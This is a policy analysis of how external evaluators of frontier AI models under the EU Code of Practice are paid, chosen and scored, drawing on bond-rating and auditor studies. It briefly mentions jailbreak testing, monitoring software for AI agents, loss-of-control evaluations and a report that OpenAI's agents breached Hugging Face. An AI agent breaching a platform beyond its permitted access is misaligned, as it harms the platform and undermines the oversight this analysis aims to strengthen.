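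Small evaluators may not have enough people to rotate. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, who thinks that very few of them work directly on model evaluations. METR could move people from one provider to another, but they would arrive knowing a rival's secrets. A few months of other work between two providers would reduce that danger, but it would also keep scarce experts from embedded work for part of the year.

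A cooling-off period addresses the risk that embedded evaluators will soften their findings because they hope to work for the provider. If they could not join the provider for a year after their placement ended, a job offer would be less tempting and would come too late to affect the report. The rule may be difficult to enforce in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. It could also discourage good engineers from becoming embedded evaluators.

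Disclosure might achieve much of the same effect. Each provider could report to the AI Office how many of its embedded evaluators it had hired within a year of their work there, and the Office could consider a high number when judging the next team's independence. Evaluators would remain free to change jobs, but an evaluation organisation that regularly lost staff to the companies it tested would have to explain why its reports deserved trust.

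## Who pays the evaluator

Rules on shares and job offers limit personal conflicts of interest, but the evaluator still needs funding. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to supply resources for the tests but doesn't mention a fee, so it is unclear whether they must also pay the evaluator's staff.

This gap could make it easier to avoid outside testing. Suppose a provider publishes a call for evaluators and keeps it open for 20 business days, but offers only access to the model and no pay, so no qualified evaluator can afford to apply. On a literal reading, the provider has searched and failed, so it may go ahead without an external evaluation. This is hardly a genuine search, and the AI Office could prevent it by asking every provider that reports a failed search how much it offered to pay.

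### Source, amount and conditions

Who supplies an evaluator's money, who sets the amount and whether payment depends on the result are separate questions, though people often conflate them when arguing about paid evaluators. A provider can pay a fee that somebody else sets. A foundation with no link to any provider can still make its funding depend on results, for instance by renewing grants only for groups that find serious dangers.

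Payment that openly depends on an evaluation's results is the easiest problem to solve, because nearly everyone rejects it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) rules it out for all outside assessments, Apollo Research does not accept work on those terms, and the AI Evaluator Forum demands in its open letter that payment not depend on results.

Under these rules, an evaluator's pay can still depend on the result in less obvious ways. If the last instalment is due only when the provider "accepts" the report, the provider can withhold the money until the wording is more favourable. Payment in the provider's shares also depends on the result, since a harsh report could lower the share price. The hope of another contract is the hardest incentive to remove, because it doesn't have to be written into any clause.

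### A fee from the provider

When the provider pays the evaluator a fee, the cost falls on the company that creates the risk and can best afford it. Fees also let evaluators grow as providers release more models. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it.

Under its November 2025 policy, Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price, at least until the field develops better arrangements. It refuses grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, also charges AI developers market rates where practical. In *We are committed to transparency*, it explains that it does not want to subsidise private companies, and it caps money from them at 10% of its annual revenue.

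An evaluator paid by the developer has an obvious bias towards keeping the client. Readers may be unable to judge how strong that bias is. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 make the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by them would presumably need OpenAI's permission to reveal its fee. FAR.AI promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers, which gives readers most of what they need without revealing any single contract. Evaluators under the Code could do the same, and give the AI Office the exact fee.

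Evaluators may receive money from sources other than evaluation fees. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It raised money from investors to build a separate product business, starting with software that monitors AI agents. It is giving priority to customers at the frontier of building or using such agents. These customers could include providers whose models it evaluates.

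Apollo's published norms, written two months earlier, don't mention product sales. If a provider bought the monitoring software for all its engineers, the licence could easily be worth more than the evaluation. The sale might also breach the Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. That is a useful safeguard, but limiting sales to the companies it evaluates would address the problem more directly.

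### Evidence from bond ratings

Credit rating agencies offer some of the best evidence on whether the payer affects the judgement. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974.

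Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the four-year gap as a natural experiment. For corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, they compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bond, before and after S&P's switch. A recession or a change in the bond market should affect both ratings, so if S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's just after the switch, the change in who paid is the likely cause.

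As expected, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

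The comparison alone does not show which ratings were right, since S&P might have been too strict when investors paid. Better evidence of bias is that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. The journal version (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) identifies the second group by its lower credit quality. If S&P had been correcting over-strict ratings in general, it should have raised its ratings for other bonds too.

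The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, views the issuer-pays model more favourably, arguing that it seems to produce accurate ratings that are useful to investors. The institute asks whether safety certification could learn from it. The two views are compatible, because a rating can be slightly too generous and still contain a lot of information. But for an AI model close to a danger threshold, a slightly generous evaluation may change the decision.

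Several differences suggest that the bias could be larger among AI evaluators:

- Rating agencies have many clients, whereas the drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 providers. Losing one would hurt an evaluator much more.
- A few months' delay to a major AI model could cost a provider far more than a bond issuer saved in interest.
- Investors can eventually compare ratings with actual defaults. If an evaluator calls a catastrophe unlikely and none happens, that is very weak evidence that the evaluator was right.

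An AI evaluation produces scores and transcripts as well as a verdict, so another expert can check part of the work. But an evaluator can be lenient without writing anything false. It could spend two days trying to get past the model's refusals when ten would have been reasonable, then accurately report the low score it got.

The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. To check for this bias, the AI Office could occasionally have a second evaluator, which the provider does not pay, repeat some of the tests on the same model. The second evaluator's scores would serve as a comparison, as Moody's ratings did in the study. If the paid evaluator regularly reported lower scores on dangerous capabilities, the Office would have good reason to examine that evaluator's methods.

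### Unpaid work and free tokens

METR does not charge AI companies for evaluations. It presents this as a result of putting independence first, and notes the drawback that it has to compete with the same companies for staff (Barnes, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). An evaluator that charges no fee has none to lose, and readers can understand this safeguard without studying a contract.

METR writes that it has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (free use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI counts credits for using its models as a form of compensation. Whether METR works without compensation from the companies therefore depends partly on whether free tokens count as compensation.

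How the evaluator uses its free tokens matters more. Tokens used to test the provider's own model are a cost of the test, which the Code requires the provider to cover. Tokens that support the evaluator's other work are closer to a donation. If 20 employees each used €500 worth a day for 220 working days, the companies would be giving the evaluator €2.2 million worth of tokens a year. An evaluator could publish the approximate value of its free tokens and buy those it needs for unrelated work.

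Unpaid evaluation also shifts the cost of a provider's compliance to someone else. When METR tests a model for free, its donors pay the staff who do this work for one of the world's richest companies. The independence may be worth it, but donations are unlikely to cover testing for every risk in every major model.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Donors can pay for work that no provider would order, and their money can keep an evaluator going after it loses a provider's goodwill. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and several individuals. In an appeal for donations, Transluce said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding. It wants to build that revenue into a sustainable business, with donations supporting public service work when commercial incentives favor other work. Apollo has also relied on philanthropy. Open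 Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, recorded a grant of $2,178,700 in *Apollo Research general support*.

Bak-Coleman argued on 28 November 2026 that this money makes evaluators less independent than they appear. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman doubts that placing a charity between the investor and the evaluator removes the investor's influence. He asks how people would react to the same arrangement in the oil, tobacco or pharmaceutical industries.

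His argument is partly about legitimacy, meaning whether the public can reasonably trust evaluators with these ties, and it doesn't require a donor to have changed a report. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that safety groups that depend on wealth from Anthropic may lose some of their ability to call for limits on the company, even if it is currently behaving well and everyone involved is honest.

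Bak-Coleman expected to hear that some billionaires had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former AI company employees had sold their shares. Selling is a good answer to the financial concern. Moving the shares to a charity is a weaker one because, although the donor no longer profits personally, the charity's budget still depends on the share price. If a foundation holds €2 billion of a provider's shares and a harsh report lowers the price by 1%, the foundation loses €20 million, which could be several times its annual grant to the evaluator.

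Future grants may depend even more on AI companies' success. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Most of that could go to causes unrelated to AI. But Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Stan, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. The rise in AI companies' value would then partly fund outside scrutiny of those companies.

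A better reply to Bak-Coleman is that donors to AI evaluators may want the opposite of what his comparison with tobacco suggests. A tobacco company that funds health research wants to sell cigarettes, whereas many of these donors give because they think AI is dangerous. Their funding may still bias an evaluator, since one that hopes for another grant may have a reason to sound alarmed.

METR can also cite its range of donors, since no single donor is likely to matter as much as a main client would. METR's *Why donate?* adds that the organisation cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. As worded, that rule does not cover outside investors or former employees who kept their shares. AEF-1 does not answer Bak-Coleman's objection either, because its checklist has no specific question about donors' holdings.

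Bak-Coleman is right that these ties deserve disclosure, but philanthropic money still seems safer than a fee from the provider. A provider that dislikes a report can decline to hire the evaluator again. A foundation with shares in the provider would have to notice the effect on its portfolio, care more about that than about its mission, and then cut the grant. An evaluator could reduce the remaining concern by naming every donor that supplies more than, say, 5% of its income and stating whether that donor has large holdings in AI companies. Multi-year grants would also help, because a donor could not respond to each report by cutting its funding.

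### Public money

The UK's AISI is funded by taxpayers, so it needs neither fees nor donors. It is also among METR's supporters. Public money suits evaluations with little commercial value, such as repeating another evaluator's test, and a government can pay for secure facilities that small evaluators could not afford. But ministers set the budget, so an institute may hesitate to criticise a company whose investment those ministers are trying to attract.

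Public funding also does not guarantee access to the model. AISI had the expertise and did not need OpenAI's money, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), it could not properly test whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. It therefore could not verify OpenAI's claim that the company's own external red-teaming had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

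The AI Office already pays for some evaluation expertise. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the Office on assessing loss of control. This does not make METR dependent on any provider, but if the Office later scored METR as an evaluator, it would be in the awkward position of judging its own contractor. Having different staff manage the contract and the scoring would probably be enough to address this.

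Smaller providers may be able to get public help with external evaluation. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories that are small or medium-sized enterprises, or small mid-caps (slightly larger companies), may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources". This doesn't entitle them to money. The Office could offer a grant, computing time or just a list of suitable evaluators. If it pays, it should pay the evaluator directly, because a grant that passes through the provider would leave the provider in control of the fee.

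### A levy paid into a common pool

Providers could also pay a levy into a common pool, which would then pay evaluators at published rates. Suppose ten providers each release two major models a year, and each model needs testing for four risks at €400,000 per test. The pool would need €32 million a year. If the levy were based on turnover, a provider would save nothing by claiming an exemption or failing to find an evaluator, whereas a provider that pays its evaluator directly avoids the whole fee in either case.

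The main benefit is that the provider no longer sets the evaluator's fee. In a €400,000 evaluation of cyber-attack risk, for example, the provider's money funds the work either way, and the evaluator receives the fee regardless of its findings.

| Stage | Fee negotiated with the provider | Same fee from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | The provider can press for a narrower test or a discount | A published rate and minimum scope apply |
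| A worrying result calls for two more weeks, at €100,000 | The provider decides whether to pay for them | The pool's managers decide |
| The next model, after a harsh report | The provider can offer €300,000 | The rate is still €400,000 |

The most important difference between the provider and the pool is probably how each would handle an evaluator's request for two more weeks. The provider may have a launch date to meet and good reason to hope the evaluator stops looking for problems. The pool's managers have no product to launch, but they would need enough technical knowledge to turn down requests that would only bring the evaluator more income.

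Evaluators paid from a pool would want to please its managers, so neither providers nor evaluators should control the board. A single published rate might be too low for difficult tests and too high for easy ones. The Code does not provide for a levy, and a compulsory one would probably need new legislation. Signatories could set up a voluntary pool sooner, and in one of the Code's recitals they already recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. But a voluntary pool would lose money whenever a provider left.

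A pool also would not protect an evaluator's next contract if providers still chose whom to hire. If a harsh report cut the chance of a repeat €400,000 contract from 80% to 40%, the evaluator would lose €160,000 in expected revenue, even at the pool's fixed rate. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat addressed this problem by paying auditors from a central pool and randomly assigning them to factories.

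## Whether the provider's choice undermines independence

A common pool could set the evaluator's fee, but the provider would still decide who gets the work. An evaluator with sound finances and no personal ties may still have a reason not to annoy the provider that chooses it.

### How a provider chooses

Under Appendix 3.5, a provider that already knows which evaluator it wants can appoint that evaluator without a public call, a shortlist or a second candidate. The appendix mentions a public call, open for 20 business days, only as an example of the search that a signatory must have made if it ends up appointing nobody.

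The provider explains its choice afterwards, in the Model Report. Measure 7.4, as reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, requires "an explanation of the choice of evaluator based on the qualification criteria". Those criteria presumably cover expertise, security and confidentiality, but not independence. On a literal reading, a provider could give a complete explanation without mentioning that it supplies most of the evaluator's income. Such an evaluator would still fail the independence condition, but the AI Office might not learn about the income unless it asked.

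It is also unclear whether the provider must compare candidates. An evaluator's expertise explains why the provider could choose it, but not why it was preferred to two others with the same expertise. The word "choice" arguably requires both explanations. The AI Office could settle this by asking the provider to name each candidate it rejected and briefly say why.

Measure 7.4 has a gap for providers that use an evaluator for only some risks. It requires a provider to justify going without one "if no independent external evaluator was involved", so a provider that hired an evaluator for cyber-attacks but not for the other three risks might claim that it has nothing to justify. This argument is weak, because the duty in Appendix 3.5 applies to each risk separately, but guidance could rule it out.

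The explanation may also come too late to affect the choice. Providers must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can allow a provider acting in good faith up to 15 more business days. The interim report must describe whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision to release, but it need not explain why the provider chose them. The Office may therefore first learn of a poor choice after many people are already using the model.

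### From choice to lenient findings

The case against provider choice rests on three premises:

1. Evaluators want future appointments and continued access to models.
2. Providers prefer findings that are mild, or that arrive too late to delay a release.
3. Providers can tell in advance which evaluators are likely to be mild.

If all three are true, lenient evaluators get more work, while strict ones get less or become more lenient. Findings then gradually shift in providers' favour.

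Most evaluators almost certainly want providers to invite them back. Even METR, which charges no fee, needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model. The main exceptions are government institutes and university groups that want to run one test and publish it. Evaluators also need the trust of donors, staff and other clients, whom they could lose if somebody else finds a danger they missed. But that may take years or never happen, whereas the provider sees a harsh report right away.

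It is less certain whether providers prefer mild findings. A provider that releases a dangerous model risks fines, lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and its safety staff usually want to know what is wrong. A serious finding may even be welcome three months before launch, when there is time to fix the problem, but it is expensive two weeks before. Many providers would probably like strict advice in private and a mild report for the AI Office.

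The Code gives providers a reason to prefer late findings. A provider only has to attach reports that are "available", which excludes unfinished ones. If a report finished later undermines the provider's case that the risks are acceptable, the provider has to update the Model Report within a reasonable time, but the model may already be on sale by then.

Providers are well placed to judge how lenient an evaluator is, because they also test their models themselves. If a provider's own staff have found five ways past a safeguard and the evaluator finds one, the provider has evidence of leniency that nobody else has. It can also learn a lot from the first conversation, since an evaluator that asks for six weeks and a version of the model without safeguards will probably find more problems than one that accepts four days and the public version.

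These predictions are rough because the field is young, evaluators' staff change and each new model needs new tests. The argument still works if a provider can recognise the strictest and the most lenient evaluators, which it may be able to do even if it cannot rank those in between.

The argument therefore establishes a tendency, whose size depends mostly on how much a provider could lose from an accurate report. Selection alone would change findings slowly, because each provider makes only a few appointments a year. Findings could change much sooner if evaluators anticipate what providers want and adjust their findings during their first contract.

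### Honest evaluators and a biased choice

A provider's choice of evaluator can distort results even if every evaluator reports its findings honestly. For example, three honest evaluators who differ only in skill and method might detect a model's dangerous ability 90%, 70% and 40% of the time. Choosing among them at random would give an average detection rate of 67%, but a provider that chose the third would reduce it to 40%.

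The choice also changes how reliable a clean report is. Suppose 30 out of 100 models have the dangerous ability and no evaluator ever raises a false alarm. The third evaluator would catch 12 of the 30 and clear the other 88 models, of which 18, or about one in five, would be dangerous. That figure would be one in eight with a random choice of evaluator and about one in 24 with the first evaluator.

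No conflict-of-interest policy would prevent this, because none of the evaluators has a conflict. The provider need not have bad intentions either. The third evaluator may be cheaper, faster and more pleasant to work with, partly because it does less. A provider can also have a good reason to avoid a strict evaluator, since one that detects more real dangers may also raise more false alarms. The AI Office would need to see the test records to tell whether a provider is avoiding false alarms or the detection of real dangers.

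### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that took the choice of auditor away from the companies being audited. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hired and paid.

The system's safeguards required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the required measurements.

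The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The others got a new one:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements;
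- in the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of readings as above the limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat measurements. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

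Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme. If AI evaluators respond to incentives similarly, a strict report on one provider's model is weak evidence that the evaluator will be strict with another provider.

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because every plant under the new system also got the central fund, the fixed fee and the re-checks. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each. The researchers found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year, but this does not isolate the effect of random assignment.

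The parts may also work only in combination, so a regulator that copied random assignment alone should not expect an 80% improvement. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings. Re-checks would do little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor would still have reason to skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

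Gujarat is also an extreme case. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results, and a pollution reading is much easier to repeat than an assessment of whether a model might deceive its developer. The experiment is most useful as evidence that certification and time limits, which Gujarat already had, can fail badly when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

### Municipal auditors in Italy

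An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of choice. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who reviewed their municipality's budget. The August 2011 reform replaced that choice with a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when the current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that had already switched with those that had not yet switched.

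The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Municipalities increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surplus by 8%. They did this by collecting more property tax, without cutting spending.

The effect was larger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor was in a first term and could still be reappointed. Vannutelli treats this as suggestive evidence that the hope of reappointment made auditors lenient, which is the first premise of the argument against provider choice. The finding also suggests a simpler remedy than a random draw. A provider could appoint an evaluator for a fixed period, such as its next three major models, and be barred from reappointing it immediately afterwards.

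The reform changed more than who chooses the auditor. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the pool, and larger municipalities could draw only auditors with a minimum level of experience. The study also measured the health of municipal budgets, which is an indirect sign of honest auditing. Even so, the study is better evidence than Gujarat on the effect of who appoints the auditor.

Vannutelli also reports that the benefits of drawing auditors at random grew with the auditor's expertise, which suggests a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and getting someone who knows the subject. Italy had thousands of accountants to draw from, but Europe has far fewer people who can test a model for loss of control.

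The reform didn't last in full. In December 2019, large municipalities won back the power to appoint the head of their audit committee.

### The defence of provider choice

Developers have a reasonable case for choosing their own evaluators. Much of it appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices at the Forum's member companies. The report does not cover assessments of regulatory compliance, so applying it to the Code takes some care.

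One reason is technical fit. The Forum distinguishes outside assessors who confirm the developer's own tests from those who test the model with different methods and those who supply expertise the developer lacks. A group that excels at breaking safeguards may be poor at checking a statistical argument, and the developer often knows best which skill it needs. The Forum adds that methods vary in quality and that few experts combine deep knowledge of a risk with skill in eliciting a model's abilities, so choosing assessors requires care.

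This argument is convincing when the outsider fills a gap in the provider's own team. A company that needs a toxicologist to help design its internal tests should be free to hire the one it likes. The argument is much less convincing when the toxicologist must judge whether the company's conclusions are right, because her willingness to disagree then matters at least as much as her fit. Careful selection is still necessary, but someone other than the provider can do it.

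Security is a better argument for letting the provider veto evaluators than for letting it choose one freely. The provider would suffer most if an evaluator leaked an unreleased model, so it should be able to refuse an evaluator with weak security. But if four evaluators have adequate security, the risk of a leak is little reason to let the provider choose among them.

The speed of assignment matters because providers control their release schedules and often change them. The Forum wants developers to engage assessors when their work is most likely to produce useful results. A public body that took two months to assign an evaluator could delay a release or, more likely, leave too little time for the test. The body could mostly avoid this problem by assigning evaluators once a year, before anyone knows the launch dates.

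Concern for reputation gives providers a reason to choose good evaluators only if readers can tell good evaluators from weak ones and providers want to convince someone. Defenders of provider choice can also argue that a weak evaluator will convince nobody, but readers of a clean report cannot see what the evaluator missed. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, yet plants kept buying them because the rules required an audit. Some providers may likewise come to hire evaluators only to satisfy Appendix 3.5.

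Using several evaluators at once is the most promising defence. The Frontier Model Forum says that confidence in a model's safety grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. If all three honest evaluators tested the same model and their misses were unrelated, at least one would detect the dangerous ability 98% of the time. The real figure would be lower because evaluators share methods and blind spots, but it would be at least the 90% that the first achieves alone. A provider's preferences do much less harm when the provider adds evaluators than when it replaces one with another, though three lenient evaluators with the same habits would add little.

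### The incentive to find nobody

A provider can also end up with no evaluator. The exemption in Appendix 3.5 applies when signatories "fail to appoint" a qualified independent evaluator despite an early search, which is broader than failing to find one. A provider that finds a qualified evaluator but cannot agree with it on publication terms has also failed to appoint one. But if the provider's own unreasonable terms caused the failure, it can hardly claim to have failed *despite* its efforts.

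Stricter criteria make this outcome more likely. Suppose twelve groups answer a public call for biological testing. Seven meet a demanding standard of expertise, four of those have a Type II security report, and two of those four stay under a low limit on income from any one provider. Both are busy that month. Each rule is defensible, but together they result in no outside test, which is worse for safety than a test by the third- or fourth-best group.

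The provider also has practical reasons not to appoint an evaluator. Appointing one means sharing the model, supporting the test and risking an unwelcome finding, whereas a provider that appoints nobody only has to allow for some extra uncertainty. If its own estimate is already far below its limit, a slightly wider safety margin may change nothing. The exemption is therefore least demanding for the providers that are most confident in their own tests, whether or not those tests are good.

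The provider also judges whether each applicant meets the criteria, so it could accept two years of experience from a friendly applicant and demand five from a critic. The AI Office could look for such double standards when it reads the provider's justification for using the exemption. It could ask for a list of all applicants, the reason for each rejection, and the standard the provider applied to evaluators of its earlier models.

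It would be better to be strict about shortcomings that cannot be fixed in a few weeks and flexible about the rest. A group with weak security can work in another organisation's secure facility, and a team without a chemist can borrow one, but a group that would close without the provider's money cannot become independent before the launch.

A provider that finds no fully qualified evaluator could also hire the best-qualified candidate and report where it fell short. The Code neither requires nor forbids this. The AI Office could treat a refusal as a sign that the search was not serious, and as a reason to consider sending in its own experts.

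### Other ways to choose

The three honest evaluators make the alternatives easy to compare. The table covers the worst case, in which the provider always wants the evaluator who detects least. Where two evaluators test the same model, their misses are assumed to be unrelated.

| Who chooses | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| The provider | 40% |
| A random draw, after the provider strikes out one name | 55% |
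| A random draw from all three | 67% |
| A random draw, after the regulator removes the weakest | 80% |
| The provider picks one, and a draw adds one of the other two | 88% |
| A regulator that knows who is best | 90% |

Assignment by the regulator looks best, but the AI Office would have to know which evaluator is best. It could learn this over time by comparing evaluators' results, and it will need some of this knowledge anyway to appoint experts for its own evaluations. Assignment would also give evaluators a reason to please the Office. They might exaggerate dangers if they thought the Office wanted to look vigilant, or play them down if it came under political pressure to go easy on the industry. The Office might also find it awkward to criticise the work of an evaluator it had picked itself.

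Evaluators drawn at random don't have to please anyone to be chosen, but how well the draw works depends heavily on who is on the list. Removing the weakest evaluator raises the detection rate from 67% to 80%, while letting the provider strike out one name without giving a reason lowers it to 55%. Providers should therefore have to show a real security problem or conflict of interest before they can exclude anyone. The list also has to include enough evaluators for each risk. If only three groups can test for loss of control, and one is busy and another works for a rival, only one is left and the choice is no longer random.

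The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would act as a neutral intermediary, accrediting private auditors and assigning them to audits. AI companies that opted in would fund the system through fees. The Federation prefers private auditors under government oversight partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

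The proposal overstates the problem when it describes AI safety claims as relying entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they select. Government institutes also test models, although they need the company's cooperation. But the central idea is sound, because it separates the company from both choosing and paying the evaluator, as the Gujarat experiment did.

The main weakness is that participation would be voluntary. A company that expected a strict auditor could stay out, so membership would need to bring some advantage. In the EU, for example, the AI Office could accept assignment by a clearinghouse as a sufficient explanation of the choice under Measure 7.4. A European version would also need re-checks of the auditors' work, since neutral assignment does not make a superficial test more thorough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*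 (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A clean report from a neutrally assigned but superficial auditor would be an example, because the company could cite it with more authority than a report it had commissioned itself.

For now, the most practical option is probably to let the provider pick one evaluator and have someone else draw a second at random. The provider still gets an evaluator who suits its model and schedule, and the second evaluator makes a lenient choice easier to detect. Using two evaluators costs about twice as much, so it makes most sense for models that are close to a danger threshold. Signatories could start without any change to the Code, because Appendix 3.5 requires them to "ensure" that qualified independent evaluators test the model, which they can do without choosing every evaluator themselves.

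## How the AI Office scores and appoints evaluators

The AI Office has to decide whether each evaluator was qualified and independent enough, regardless of who chose them. It is developing a scoring system so that it can judge all evaluators by the same criteria instead of starting from scratch with each Model Report. The Commission also chooses its own experts under Article 92 of the Act, under separate rules that are stricter in several ways.

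### The July 2026 proposal

The AI Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. It had selected 20 through a public call, looking for experience in evaluating systemic risks and good work on AI governance. On 21 October it published a summary and a report that responds to the participants' points.

The proposed criteria cover domain expertise, evaluation skill and independence. According to the European Commission's summary, participants gave positive feedback but raised some questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The system is provisional, since the Office says its current views may change as the field develops.

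The requests for clarification are unsurprising, because the Office has to decide how much a fee from the provider lowers an evaluator's score for financial independence.

Experience in running evaluations was one of the selection criteria for the workshop, so some participants will probably be scored under a system they helped shape. This is hard to avoid when so few people know the work, but established evaluators benefit from criteria that reward a long record and are lenient about client fees. The Office could balance their advice by also consulting people who have regulated auditors or drug trials.

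The Office may not publish the whole system, since it describes its aim as "developing and communicating (parts of)" one. It also seems undecided about publishing grades. Its November call for the workshop on embedded evaluation refers to the July criteria as a baseline. In the call, the European Commission asks what role public "qualification tiers" could play for embedded evaluators and who could grade them, giving the AI Office as an example.

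### What a score adds to pass or fail

The conditions in Appendix 3.5 are pass or fail, so a score cannot replace them. The Office still has to decide what level of expertise is adequate. But a score records how far an evaluator is above or below that level, which is useful in at least three situations.

Suppose two groups fail to qualify as evaluators of biological risk. One has run several good evaluations but has no virologist, and the other has never tested a model. A pass-or-fail test gives both the same result. With separate scores for domain expertise and evaluation skill, a provider could see that the first group only needs to add a virologist.

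A score would also help the Office question a provider's choice of evaluator. If a provider hires an evaluator that barely passes when a much better one was available, a pass-or-fail test would not show the difference, because both pass. With scores, the Office could ask why the provider chose the weaker one. There may be an innocent reason, such as the better evaluator being fully booked, but a provider that did this for every release would need to justify the pattern.

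The Office could also expect more of evaluators who assess riskier models. An evaluator just above the minimum may be good enough for a small variant of an older model, but a model close to a danger threshold should have one of the best.

Because the field is so young, the difference between a 6 and a 7 for expertise in loss of control may be mostly noise. Three or four broad levels would reflect this uncertainty better than a 100-point scale.

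### When expertise offsets dependence

The most serious danger is that a high score for expertise makes up for a low score for independence. In a hypothetical example with an invented scale and pass mark, two evaluators can each earn up to 10 points on each of three criteria, and each needs 20 points in total to pass.

| | Domain expertise | Evaluation skill | Independence | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
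| Evaluator A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 | Pass |
| Evaluator B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 | Fail |

Evaluator A has brilliant staff but gets 70% of its income from the provider and would have to close without that income. Evaluator B is competent and has no such financial dependence. A gets the higher total score, even though it clearly fails the Code's independence condition and B arguably meets every condition.

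Multiplying the points would penalise A more, giving it 180 against B's 252. But an evaluator with scores of 10, 10 and 3 would reach 300 and still beat B. The reliable solution is to set a minimum score for each criterion. If the minimum were 6, B would pass and A would fail, however good its scientists were.

The same problem can occur within independence. An evaluator whose managers have no link to the provider could score well on management independence while getting all its money from the provider. The Code excludes each kind of dependence separately, so each kind of independence needs its own minimum score. Information security needs one for the same reason.

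### Working for points

Once evaluators know what earns points, some will pursue the points instead of the quality they are meant to measure. If publications count, they may split one method into three papers. Counting publications would also make evaluators whose best work is confidential look worse than they are, a problem the Office raised in its November call.

Evaluators can also manipulate their independence scores. Suppose an evaluator gets €400,000 of its €1 million annual income from one provider, a share of 40%. It then takes on a €1 million project for another client and passes nearly all the money to subcontractors. The provider's share falls to 20%, but the evaluator depends on the provider's money just as much as before.

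To make such tricks harder, it seems better for the Office to publish its criteria and keep its checks unpredictable than to keep part of the scoring system secret. It could pick an old evaluation at random and ask for its logs, or ask what the evaluator would do if its largest client left next month. Secrecy would make a bad score harder to challenge, and evaluators with good contacts in the Office might learn the secret parts anyway.

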